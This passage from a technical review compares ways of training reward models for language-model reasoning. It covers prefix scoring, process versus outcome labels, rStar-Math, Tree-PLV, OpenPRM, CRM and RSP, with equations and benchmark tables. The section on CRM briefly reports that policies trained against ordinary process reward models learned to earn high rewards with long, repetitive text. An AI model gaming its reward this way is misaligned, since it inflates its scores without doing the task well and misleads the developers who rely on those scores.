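Without a loss on prefixes, whole-output pairs can help the model score them only if the network generalises from finished to unfinished text. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this at Meta by training seven language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on most of a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. On held-out pairs, the reward models identified the better response 84% to 94% of the time from the full text, but only 48% to 60% of the time from the first half of each response, where guessing would give 50%.

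Part of that drop is unavoidable, because the first half of a response may not reveal which response in a pair turns out better. But Nikulkov recovered much of it without new labels by adding two squared-error terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls each token's score towards the final token's score, and the other pulls it towards the next token's. Both terms hold their targets fixed, so they don't pull the final score towards the earlier ones. A prefix's score then approximates the average final score of the responses that begin with it.

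Accuracy on half-responses rose from 52.0% to 74.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 60.1% to 88.9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on full responses stayed within about half a point of the baseline. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained only 5 points on half-responses.

Predicting how a response will turn out is still easier than finding its mistakes. A version trained on maths solutions labelled only for their final answers scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, and implicit process rewards scored 43.2 with the same data. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored much higher, at 78.3.

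Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *OpenPRM* when they used three existing outcome reward models to score only the opening segments of RewardBench responses. On the harder chat and reasoning categories, accuracy rose and then fell as the segments got longer. The two tests used different pairs, and many of RewardBench's rejected responses may be recognisable from their first few sentences. A developer who wants to rely on generalisation should probably measure it on truncated examples of the actual task.

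### rStar-Math: one score for steps and solutions

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, describes a reward model that learns from both kinds of pairs, called a process preference model. It guides a small language model during Monte Carlo tree search. Each run of the search, called a rollout, follows a path through a tree of steps to an answer and then updates the value of every step on that path.

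The training data come from the same kind of search:

1. **Grow a tree.** The language model writes eight candidates for each step, each with a piece of Python code. The search discards any candidate whose code fails to run. It normally makes 16 rollouts per problem.

2. **Estimate step values.** A rollout that reaches the right answer adds 1 to every step on its path, and one that reaches a wrong answer subtracts 1. Dividing a step's total by its number of visits gives its Q-value. If 70% of the rollouts through a step succeed, its Q-value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In later rounds, the reward model also supplies a starting value for each step.

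3. **Pair the intermediate steps.** At each step, the two candidates with the highest Q-values become chosen and the two with the lowest become rejected. The chosen ones must lead to a right answer and the rejected ones to a wrong answer. All four follow the same prefix.

4. **Pair whole trajectories for the final answer.** Identical reasoning rarely ends in different answers, so sibling pairs are scarce at the last step. The researchers instead take the two correct trajectories with the highest average Q-values and the two incorrect ones with the lowest. These trajectories needn't share any steps.

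5. **Train.** Two chosen and two rejected items make four pairs, and the loss is their average:

loss = −(1/4) × [sum over the four pairs of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))]

The backbone is the language model that wrote the solutions, after fine-tuning, and training lasts one epoch.

Guan and colleagues chose pairs because they didn't trust the exact Q-values. They argue that even with many rollouts, it's difficult to tell which of several correct steps is best, but that Q-values reliably separate good steps from bad ones. They therefore pair only steps with the highest and lowest Q-values, which gives the model little training in telling similar steps apart.

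At the end of a search, the system returns the trajectory with the highest score. This requires comparing finished solutions from different branches, and only the whole-trajectory pairs directly train the model to do that.

#### A score between −1 and 1

The final layer applies tanh to its output, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2, so the model never gives a preference a probability above σ(2), or 88%, and the loss on a pair never falls below 0.13. The limit keeps the scores finite even when one candidate wins every comparison.

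It also restricts the free constant, but not in a helpful way. If a pair always goes the same way, the best scores are exactly 1 and −1, so no constant can be added to them. In the small tree, A1 and B1 would both get 1 and A2 and B2 would both get −1, so B1 would still outrank A2. A real network shares its parameters across all prefixes and won't fit every pair this closely, but the loss on sibling pairs pushes it toward these scores.

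#### What the ablation compares

Guan and colleagues trained two other reward models with the same architecture. The first was an outcome model, trained with a pairwise loss on whole trajectories. They selected its training pairs by average Q-value, as they did for the final-answer pairs above. They trained the second to predict each step's Q-value with a squared-error loss. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

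| Reward model | Training data | Used with | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Whole-output pairs | Best-of-N | 82.6 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| Step-value model | Q-values for each step | Tree search | 88.2 | 46.7 | 62.9 |
| Process preference model | Step-level and whole-output pairs | Tree search | 89.4 | 50.0 | 65.3 |

The outcome model only chose among finished solutions, while the other two guided the search that produced them. Its lower scores therefore reflect both the training data and how the system used the model. Tree search also considers 32 candidates at each step, compared with 8 or 16 complete solutions in total for best-of-N.

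The other two models differ only in training, so comparing them is more informative. The differences are small, such as 1.2 points on MATH (six problems out of 500) and 3.3 points on AIME (one problem out of 30). The process preference model scored higher on all seven benchmarks, though, which makes pure luck less likely. No version was trained on step-level pairs alone, so the experiment doesn't measure what the whole-trajectory pairs added.

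Better data made a larger difference. The team ran the whole procedure four times, using each round's models to generate the next round's trees. With the language model fixed at its first-round version, accuracy on MATH was 75.2% with the first round's reward model, 84.1% with the second's and 87.0% with the fourth's. The loss stayed the same throughout, but the backbone and the Q-values both improved. The team considered the first round's Q-values unreliable because that round used only eight rollouts per problem.

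### Tree-PLV: a loss along the path

Tree-PLV, an earlier method introduced in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024), applies the pairwise loss at every step after two solutions diverge. It builds its trees with best-first search, which always expands the most promising step found so far. To judge each candidate step, it estimates the step's success probability by sampling completions.

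Two siblings form a pair if their success estimates differ by at least 0.375, which would be three completions out of eight. This margin filters the data, unlike Llama 2's margin, which changes the loss. In the small tree, A and B (a difference of 0.6) form a pair, as do B1 and B2 (0.4), but A1 and A2 (0.2) don't.

The method then extends both steps into full solutions. It adds a completion that reaches the right answer to the better step, and one that reaches a wrong answer to the worse step. The loss is a sum over steps:

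loss = −Σ log σ( r(chosen solution up to step i) − r(rejected solution up to step i) )

The sum starts at the step where the solutions diverge and runs to the end. In the milk problem, Solutions A and B diverge at step 2, so they contribute three terms. The first compares the prefixes ending in 200 and 150, the second those ending in 176 and 126, and the third the complete solutions. If the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, the terms are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05. An ordinary whole-output loss would include only the last term, so the model would learn almost nothing more from the pair.

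The first term of the sum is a step-level pair and the last is a whole-output pair. The terms in between compare prefixes from different branches. If the completions run through A2 and B1, the second term compares these two cousins, which sibling pairs do not connect.

But these comparisons only go one way. The chosen solution always extends the better step and reaches the right answer, so B1 never beats A2. The training data therefore show which is better but not by how much. The gap doesn't settle at 1.25. It would if the developer sampled continuations from both steps and also kept the comparisons that the worse step won.

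He and colleagues trained their model on about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 grade-school maths problems, and used it to choose among 64 solutions to each test problem. When Mistral-7B wrote the solutions, the model's choices were correct on 82.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.9% for a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 70.7% for an outcome reward model, both trained with cross-entropy. When stronger, maths-tuned models wrote the solutions, its lead over the Math-Shepherd model shrank to one percentage point or less. All these generators are now old, and the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what the method would add today.

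They also compared applying the loss once at the end of the solution, at each step, and at every token. Applying it at each step worked best, and all three versions did better than binary classification of complete solutions. This supports the idea that a model learns more from a pair when the loss is applied along the solution rather than only at the end. Applying the loss at every token probably did worse than applying it at each step because two solutions that word the same step differently can't be meaningfully compared halfway through a sentence.

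Raising the margin improved accuracy at first, because it removed pairs whose order was mostly sampling noise, but accuracy fell when the margin reached 0.5. He et al. attribute the drop to the loss of comparisons between similar steps.

### Adding squared error to a ranking loss

Training on the success estimates themselves also makes cousins comparable. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1 model for programming, describes a single search tree that yields both a value for each step and pairs of siblings for a Bradley-Terry loss.

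Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, use both kinds of pairs in sequence. Their language model has a value head, a second output layer beside the one that predicts tokens. Like the rStar-Math model, it uses tanh to keep values between −1 and 1.

In the first stage, the language model learns to imitate good solutions while the value head learns to predict targets under squared error:

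(value of prefix − target)²

The target is the Q-value for an unfinished solution, 1 for a finished solution that is right, and −1 for a finished solution that is wrong. Steps and whole outputs therefore share one scale from the beginning. In the small tree, if every rollout reaches an answer, the targets are 0.8 for A1, 0.4 for A2, −0.2 for B1 and −1 for B2. A2 has a higher target than B1 even though no pair compares them.

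The second stage uses sibling pairs. The language model trains on them with DPO, and the value head with a ranking loss:

max(0, γ − (value of chosen − value of rejected))

A further term keeps the language model's preference gaps close to those of the value head. The ranking loss drops to exactly zero once the gap reaches γ and then stops changing the values, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing them apart. This probably helps preserve the scale from the first stage during the second.

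Chen and colleagues tested each part by removing it. They used a beam search that samples five next steps from every prefix it keeps. With one prefix, all the candidates are siblings, but with three, the search also has to compare cousins. The figures are percentages of problems solved on MATH and on OCWCourses, a harder set of university-level problems.

| Training of the value head | MATH, one prefix kept | MATH, three kept | OCWCourses, one kept | OCWCourses, three kept |
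|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error and ranking loss | 64.4 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 40.8 |
| Squared error only | 62.5 | 63.7 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Ranking loss only | 60.5 | 56.7 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

With the ranking loss alone, keeping more prefixes made the results worse on all four test sets, but it improved them on all four when both losses were used. This is the pattern expected from the small tree, and it's the clearest experimental evidence that sibling comparisons alone are not enough for a search that crosses between branches.

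The ranking loss still helped by sharpening the distinctions between siblings. However, Chen and colleagues found that a large γ pushed values towards −1 and 1 and made candidates hard to tell apart, as the tanh function could in rStar-Math. Setting γ to zero also gave worse results.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues drop the pairs altogether in *Direct Value Optimization*. They train a language model with squared error on estimated step values, and report improvements of 4% to 6% over methods that use preference pairs offline. In the rStar-Math ablation, pairs did slightly better than squared error, but the two experiments trained different kinds of model, so they don't directly conflict. Squared error depends on accurate estimates, while training on pairs only requires ranking the steps correctly, so the better choice may depend mostly on how many rollouts the developer can run.

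### OpenPRM: preference trees without right answers

All of these methods need a correct final answer to check against, which most chatbot responses don't have. *OpenPRM* uses existing outcome reward models instead.

The method samples 64 responses to each prompt and splits them into segments, roughly one per sentence. If two responses have nearly identical segments at the same point, measured by edit distance, those segments are merged into one node of a tree. Outcome reward models score each complete response, and a node's value is the average score of the responses that pass through it. Suppose three responses share an opening and score 3, 2 and 1, while two responses with a different opening score 1 and 0. The openings then have values of 2 and 0.5. Sibling nodes whose values differ by more than a threshold form a step-level pair.

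In maths, a program can sample new continuations from any prefix. OpenPRM only reuses existing responses, which takes less compute but leaves few responses under each node. In an example from the paper, two of three answers share a first sentence, and after that every branch contains a single answer. The value of a node on such a branch is the score of one complete response. A "step-level" pair from that part of the tree therefore consists of two responses with their endings cut off, ranked by the scores of the full responses.

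The training set contains about 103,000 step-level pairs from the trees and 7,221 whole-output pairs from HelpSteer2, which the researchers included so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to judge complete responses. Pairs of both kinds consist of a prompt, a shared context, and the chosen and rejected text. The model scores them all with one scalar head and trains on them with one Bradley-Terry loss. Training starts from outcome reward models that already work well and lasts one epoch.

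This raised the RewardBench scores of two of the existing models, InternRM from 87.6 to 91.1 and FsfairX from 84.4 to 89.4. On a test built from PRM800K's human step labels, InternRM's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.1% and FsfairX's from 53.3% to 64.3%. The correlation between InternRM's score and response length fell from 0.37 to 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues also compared tree pairs with outcome pairs. These are RewardBench averages:

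| Starting model | Outcome pairs | Tree pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InternRM | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| FsfairX | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86.8 | 87.2 |

The paper concludes that step-level pairs give better results, but the two columns probably differ in more than the kind of pair. The first two scores for tree pairs match those of the final models, which also trained on HelpSteer2. The Llama score for outcome pairs matches that of a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. If these are the same models, the table compares training on about 7,000 whole-output pairs with training on those same pairs plus roughly 100,000 others. The appendix lists a fine-tuned outcome version of InternRM that scored 89.6, which would reduce the advantage to 1.5 points.

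Merged sentences are similar but not identical, so the developer can give both sides of a pair the same prefix or let each keep its own wording. Separate prefixes scored 91.1 and a shared prefix scored 90.8, too small a difference to matter. But with separate prefixes, a preference may reflect differences between the prefixes as well as between the steps that follow.

The results in actual use were mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared best-of-16 selection with a beam search that keeps four partial responses, with roughly equal compute. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beam search scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses (39.9 against 35.8), but lower on MATH (52.8 against 58.8) and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. The lower scores may be partly due to poor comparisons between cousins, since OpenPRM's step-level pairs are all siblings. A beam of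 four may also produce less varied answers than 16 independent samples.

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) extends step preferences to agents that operate websites. It presents SurfPRM, a set of reward models trained on synthetic step-level pairs. On a benchmark of such pairs, the 9-billion-parameter version chose the better action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-5. But when SurfPRM guided GPT-4o on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 41.2%, probably because SurfPRM's training data came mostly from consumer websites.

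### One head, two heads, separate models or stages

None of these papers compares the main ways of combining the data under equal conditions, so the choice depends on how the developer plans to use the scores.

**A single head** is the simplest design, and rStar-Math, Tree-PLV and OpenPRM all use it. It scores both steps and complete outputs on one scale. This is reasonable in maths, because a finished solution is the limiting case of a prefix, with a success probability of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The design is harder to justify when the whole-output pairs reflect a person's overall preference and the step-level pairs reflect correctness, because one scale may not fit both.

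**Two heads** on a shared backbone let each kind of label have its own scale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a model this way on preference pairs and ratings. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, has separate outputs for progress, success and preference. Its preference head processes two videos together instead of scoring each one separately. Using this head instead of a Bradley-Terry loss raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the correct order of trajectories from 0.325 to 0.655.

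Separate heads don't solve the cousin problem, however. If the step head trains only on siblings, whole-output pairs can affect its scores only through the backbone. The developer also has to decide which head to use at each point in the search, or how to weight them if the search uses both.

**Separate models** keep the two kinds of label fully apart. One model can guide the search and the other can choose among the finished solutions. Neither kind of label can distort the other model's scores, and a solution that exploits a flaw in one model may not score well on the other. However, two models need roughly twice the memory and training, and neither benefits from the other's data. This design makes most sense when the two kinds of label measure different things.

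**Training in stages** works with any number of heads, but the order can affect the result. OpenPRM starts with models that can judge complete responses and then trains them to judge partial ones. Chen and colleagues first use squared error to establish a common scale, then refine it with sibling comparisons. With HelpSteer2's data, training on ratings before preferences worked better than the reverse. A later stage can overwrite what the model learned earlier, so it helps to keep some of the earlier data, as OpenPRM does, or to use a ranking loss that drops to zero once the gap between scores is wide enough.

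## Experiments on process-only, outcome-only and combined training

Training in stages dates back to the first comparison of outcome and process labels, in 2022. Like most later comparisons, that one used pointwise losses, so its results apply only indirectly to Bradley-Terry training.

### Grade-school maths, 2022

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a mistake. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 solutions per system. One solution gave the right number of face masks but stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

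The team trained the outcome reward model on 96 sampled solutions per problem. For the process reward model, they had only 1,560 annotated solutions, with 9,856 step labels, so they initialized it from the outcome model's parameters. The process reward model was therefore trained on both outcome and step labels.

The table shows the errors when a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions produced 96 candidates per problem. The reward models' scores weighted the vote on the final answer.

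| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a lot, and the difference between them is small. The trace error rates are also uncertain, because annotators often disagreed. For the process reward model, the trace error rate is 0.5% if both annotators must find a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough.

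The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

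This would also explain why reinforcement learning worked better when the team rewarded high scores from the outcome reward model than when it rewarded correct final answers, even though the reward model was trained to predict whether answers were correct. In runs starting from a model that had seen only a few worked examples in its prompt, rewarding correct answers gave a final-answer error of 16.6% and a trace error of 12.4%, while rewarding high scores gave 13.8% and 5.5%.

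### Competition maths, 2023

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the solution ranked highest by the process reward model was correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of candidates.

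However, the two reward models had different training sets. The outcome model learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as PRM800K contains. For PRM800K, the team favoured solutions that the current process model rated highly despite their wrong answers. The process model's advantage could therefore come partly from better-chosen solutions.

Lightman and colleagues removed this difference in a smaller experiment. They used their large process reward model in place of human annotators to label solutions from a smaller generator. They then trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large model's judgment of each step, its judgment of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer.

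Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large model's whole-solution labels also beat final-answer checks, presumably because the large model gives low scores to solutions like C in the milk problem. Step labels therefore seem to help in two ways, by catching flawed solutions with correct answers and by showing where the error is. But the experiment compared equal numbers of solutions rather than equal labelling effort, and a human takes much longer to check every step than a program takes to check an answer.

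Later projects, including *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, replaced annotators with sampled continuations because of the cost of human annotation. TIPS also obtained accurate step judgments from outcome-only reinforcement learning, which weakened the case that such judgments need step labels.

### Pairs made from corrected tool calls

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison beyond maths with *ToolComp*, a benchmark of 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as web search, a calculator or Python. At each step, the language model writes a thought, names a tool and supplies its input, and the tool returns an observation.

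The training pairs came from GPT-4o's corrections to trajectories written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o checked each complete trajectory step by step. When it found a fault, it rewrote the step, and Llama continued from the corrected version. In the milk problem, GPT-4o might replace "68 + 82 = 150" with "68 + 82 + 50 = 200". Those two steps would form a step-level pair, while the original Solution B and the finished, corrected solution would form a whole-output pair.

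This produced 14,932 step-level pairs and 11,654 whole-output pairs, or about 1.3 corrections per trajectory. Nath and colleagues split the pairs and trained with binary cross-entropy instead of a pairwise loss. This is similar to the classifier that Sun, Shen and Ton proposed.

They tested the reward models by having them pick the best of 30 trajectories:

| Model that wrote the trajectories | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
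|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 42.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on corrected trajectories | about 49% | 60.3% |

The process model also led when both were trained on 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, and its lead was largest on questions that needed 9 to 12 steps. All the reward models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment did not test the effect of model size.

The result depends heavily on how the step scores are combined. The 60.3% comes from ranking trajectories by their highest step score. Ranking by the lowest score gave 23.7%, the average 25.7% and the product 23.1%, all far below the outcome model. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest score and the average penalise a trajectory for a mistake even if it later recovers. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late, when the model's input already included most of the trajectory. The highest step score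 may therefore work partly like an outcome score.

Scoring each step as a whole also worked better (60.3%) than scoring its thought, tool and input separately (49.5%), with the observation included in both cases. Without the observation, scoring whole steps gave 55.4%.

The pairs also have problems. The original trajectory didn't have to have a wrong answer, so some of the rejected outputs may have been successful. GPT-4o wrote every correction, so either reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing, which doesn't help at test time, when Llama writes all the candidates. The study didn't train a model on both kinds of pair.

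### Linking each step to the final answer

A reward model that scores each step separately has no built-in connection between those scores and the outcome. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, add one with the chain rule of probability. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the network estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is:

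S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

After the last step, T, this is the probability that the final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores, but only when ranking finished solutions. CRM puts the product into the training loss:

- for a correct solution, −log S(T)
- for an incorrect solution, −log(1 − S(T)) − log P(first error at step z)

Suppose the network assigns h values of 0.05, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 to the four steps of Solution B. The probability of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.15. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. The two parts of the loss are 0.17 and 0.27. Only the second part needs a step label, so the training set can mix solutions with and without step labels.

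CRM treats S(t) as having the same meaning for every prefix, which should help a beam search compare prefixes with different parents. The experiments are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues trained CRM and the reward models they compared it with on Math-Shepherd's labels, using the same backbones. In best-of-128 selection on 500 MATH problems, a 3-billion-parameter CRM reached 56.6%, compared with 55.8% for PQM, 54.6% for an ordinary process reward model and 49.2% for an outcome reward model. CRM's lead was larger in beam search with 100 samples and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, where it reached 64.1% and the next-best model reached 61.1%. On problems from Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the scores were 48.4% and 43.8%.

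In reinforcement learning, each step's reward is log(1 − h(t)), which is never positive, so a language model can't increase its total reward by adding steps. Models trained against the ordinary process reward model or PQM learned to earn high rewards with long, repetitive text, while the model trained against CRM didn't. The CRM-trained model scored 77.8% on the MATH problems, compared with 76.2% for training on a final-answer check. On the 2024 AIME competition, it scored 43.3% with CRM alone and 33.3% with CRM and the answer check combined. That difference is only three problems out of 30, so the AIME results are a weak basis for comparing methods.

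Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of step labels while keeping all the outcome labels. The figures are percentages of MATH problems solved by best-of-N selection, and they include results for an ordinary process reward model.

| Share of step labels used | CRM, N = 8 | CRM, N = 128 | Ordinary, N = 8 | Ordinary, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0 | 38.2 | – | – |
| 10% | 52.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
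| 25% | 54.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 55.0 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 53.0 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 54.6 |

Training with a small share of the step labels made a large difference, and half worked nearly as well as all of them. With no step labels, performance got worse as the number of candidates grew, and at 128 candidates CRM did much worse than the ordinary outcome reward model. It isn't obvious why, since both learned from outcome labels. At least in this experiment, the chain rule helped only when there were some step labels to show where solutions go wrong.

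### Allowing a solution to recover

CRM assumes that a solution stays wrong after its first error. Newer reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore let a solution move in both directions. In their method, Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), p(t) is the probability that the working contains no uncorrected error after step t. The network estimates two numbers for each step:

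- the break probability, which is the chance that the step introduces an error if the working was valid before
- the repair probability, which is the chance that the step fixes or replaces the faulty part if the working was invalid before

The probability then updates as follows:

p(t) = p(t−1) × (1 − break) + (1 − p(t−1)) × repair

It starts at 1, before the first step. If the repair probability is always zero, the formula becomes CRM's product.

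In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, a language model simplifies 7/√75. After three sound steps, p is 0.987. In the fourth step, the model proposes cancelling a common factor of 7 that doesn't exist. This step has a break probability of 0.600 and a repair probability of 0.358, so p falls to 0.987 × 0.400 + 0.013 × 0.358, or 0.399. The fifth step correctly simplifies √75, with a break probability of 0.018 and a repair probability of 0.682. This raises p to 0.802, whereas CRM's score could not have risen after step 4. By the end of the solution, p is 0.999.

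The network's input contains two special marker tokens before the first step and after every step. One small output layer estimates the break probability by comparing the first kind of marker before and after a step, and another estimates the repair probability by doing the same with the second kind.

The loss has two parts, both binary cross-entropy:

- Step loss: −log p(t) for a step labelled valid, or −log(1 − p(t)) for one labelled invalid, averaged over the labelled steps.
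- Outcome loss: −log p(T) for a solution with a correct answer, or −log(1 − p(T)) for one with a wrong answer, averaged over the outcome-labelled solutions.

The total is their sum. A solution needs only one of the two kinds of label.

#### How far the outcome signal travels

The final probability depends on the break and repair probabilities of every step, so the outcome loss can adjust all of them. The update rule can also be written as:

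p(t) = repair + κ × p(t−1), where κ = 1 − break − repair

The factor κ is the fraction of any change in the previous probability that remains after the step. In step 5 of the example, κ is 0.30. Over several steps the factors multiply, and the outcome signal shrinks by the same factors as it propagates back through the steps.

Gan and colleagues found a median κ of only 0.092 in the trained model, so two typical steps would reduce the signal to less than 1% of its strength. When κ is close to zero, p(t) is close to the repair probability, which then acts much like a direct judgment of the current prefix. For example, the last four steps of one solution in the paper have repair probabilities between 0.84 and 0.91, although the solution has no errors to repair. The trained model seems to rely less on its history than the name "propagation" suggests.

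Blocking the outcome signal still made a clear difference. In one version, the outcome loss could adjust the final transition but not the earlier ones, and the formula for p stayed the same. The results are in the next table.

#### One kind of label or both

Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a fifth of PRM800K and on outcome labels from AceMath's reward-model data. Each training batch had three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. A filter had already removed many solutions with uncertain labels from the AceMath data, including some with correct answers but flawed working.

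The best-of-N figures are averages over six solution-writing models and 8 to 128 candidates. The beam search keeps four prefixes and samples eight continuations of each. On ProcessBench, the model's predicted error is the first step where p falls below 0.5. The reinforcement learning figures are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Version of RSP | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
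|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Both, outcome signal blocked from earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Both, no repair | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

Adding step labels to outcome labels barely improved the selection of finished solutions. It helped more in beam search, which has to judge unfinished solutions, and most on ProcessBench, where the combined model beat both the process-only and outcome-only models by more than seven points.

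Training on outcome labels alone gave better best-of-N selection than training on step labels alone, the reverse of Lightman and colleagues' result. But the outcome data were more plentiful, more recent and carefully filtered, and the team used only a fifth of PRM800K, so the comparison doesn't show that an outcome label is more useful than a set of step labels for the same solution.

The blocking test suggests that the path back to earlier steps accounts for about half of what outcome labels add in beam search. Adding outcome labels raised the score from 59.7 to 72.2 with the path open, but only to 65.5 with it blocked. The rest of the gain could come from the final transition and the shared backbone. Removing repair had a smaller effect on ProcessBench than on beam search, which makes sense because ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error.

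In the reinforcement learning test, Gan and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and so learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. They used a final-answer check as the reward and turned to the reward model only when all eight attempts were wrong. GRPO with the answer check alone averaged 63.0. Adding a reward model trained on only one kind of label lowered that average, while adding one trained on both kinds raised it.

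### Simpler ways to combine the labels

A developer could also mix the labels without modelling breaks and repairs. Gan and colleagues compared RSP with several such methods, using the same backbone. The beam search figures below are averages of their results on MATH and Gaokao problems.

| Method | Labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
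| Ordinary process reward model | Step | 69.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Outcome value model | Outcome | 73.9 | 70.0 | 37.6 | 62.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | Both | 66.1 | 57.2 | 2.1 | 61.8 |
| Joint supervision | Both | 73.6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| CRM with extra outcome data | Both | 73.4 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 61.1 |
| RSP | Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Joint supervision, the simplest mixture, trains one score on step labels where they exist and on the final outcome label for solutions without them. On best-of-N selection, it did no better than the outcome value model, which was trained without step labels. But it was far better at finding errors, and it also beat the ordinary process reward model by 4.9 points on ProcessBench. Even this simple mixture was therefore worthwhile for a developer who needs one model for both selection and error detection.

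The outcome value model scored 37.6 on ProcessBench, probably because it gives every step the label of the final answer. RSP trained only on outcome labels applies them only to the final state, and it scored 56.2. How a loss applies outcome labels can therefore greatly affect how well a model judges steps.

Pseudo-labels did worst. This method fills in missing step labels with the model's own predictions whenever they are above 0.9 or below 0.1. It did this from the start of training, when the predictions were still poor, so the model may have reinforced its own mistakes. The model's choices among finished solutions were barely better than picking one at random, which averaged 64.4. It scored 2.1 on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so it failed almost completely on at least one of the two.

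CRM did much worse in Gan and colleagues' tests, where it beat the ordinary process reward model but lost to the outcome value model and joint supervision, than in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' beam search tests, it beat the ordinary process reward model every time on Qwen backbones and nearly every time on Llama. Each team found that its own method worked best, which is common when researchers reimplement their rivals' methods.

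Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on many more step labels than RSP, scored 70.5 on ProcessBench, compared with RSP's 65.8. It scored 74.1 on best-of-N selection, about the same as RSP. More step labels may therefore still be the most reliable way to improve error detection, while cheap outcome labels are enough for choosing among finished solutions.

### How much of each kind

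Gan and colleagues also varied the amount of outcome data while keeping the step data fixed. As the ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled solutions rose from 1:1 to 9:1, beam search accuracy rose from about 69% to just above 72%, and the reinforcement learning average rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%. Best-of-N and ProcessBench results stayed roughly level. Zhang and colleagues had instead fixed the outcome labels and added step labels, which mainly helped when there were many candidates.

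The two studies got different results from training on outcome labels alone. Outcome-only RSP was within 0.2 points of the combined model on best-of-N selection, while outcome-only CRM fell 18 points short at 128 candidates. The studies used different backbones, solutions and labels, so the difference could have several causes. For example, AceMath's filtered labels may have been cleaner.

Both studies added data of one kind without removing any of the other, so they show whether extra labels help, but not how to divide a fixed labelling budget. If checking every step of a solution costs as much as 50 outcome labels, the useful comparison is between adding one step-labelled solution and adding 50 outcome-labelled ones.

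### From correctness labels to preference pairs

RSP and CRM were both trained with losses that fit the probability of an individual label. Neither ratio study used pairs, so applying their results to Bradley-Terry training is an inference, though a reasonable one for ranking solutions to the same problem. Suppose a cross-entropy model gives Solution A a 90% chance of being correct and Solution B a 15% chance. The difference in their log-odds is 3.9. Training a Bradley-Terry model on enough pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to this problem would push it toward the same gap, as in the calculation for cousins A2 and B1.

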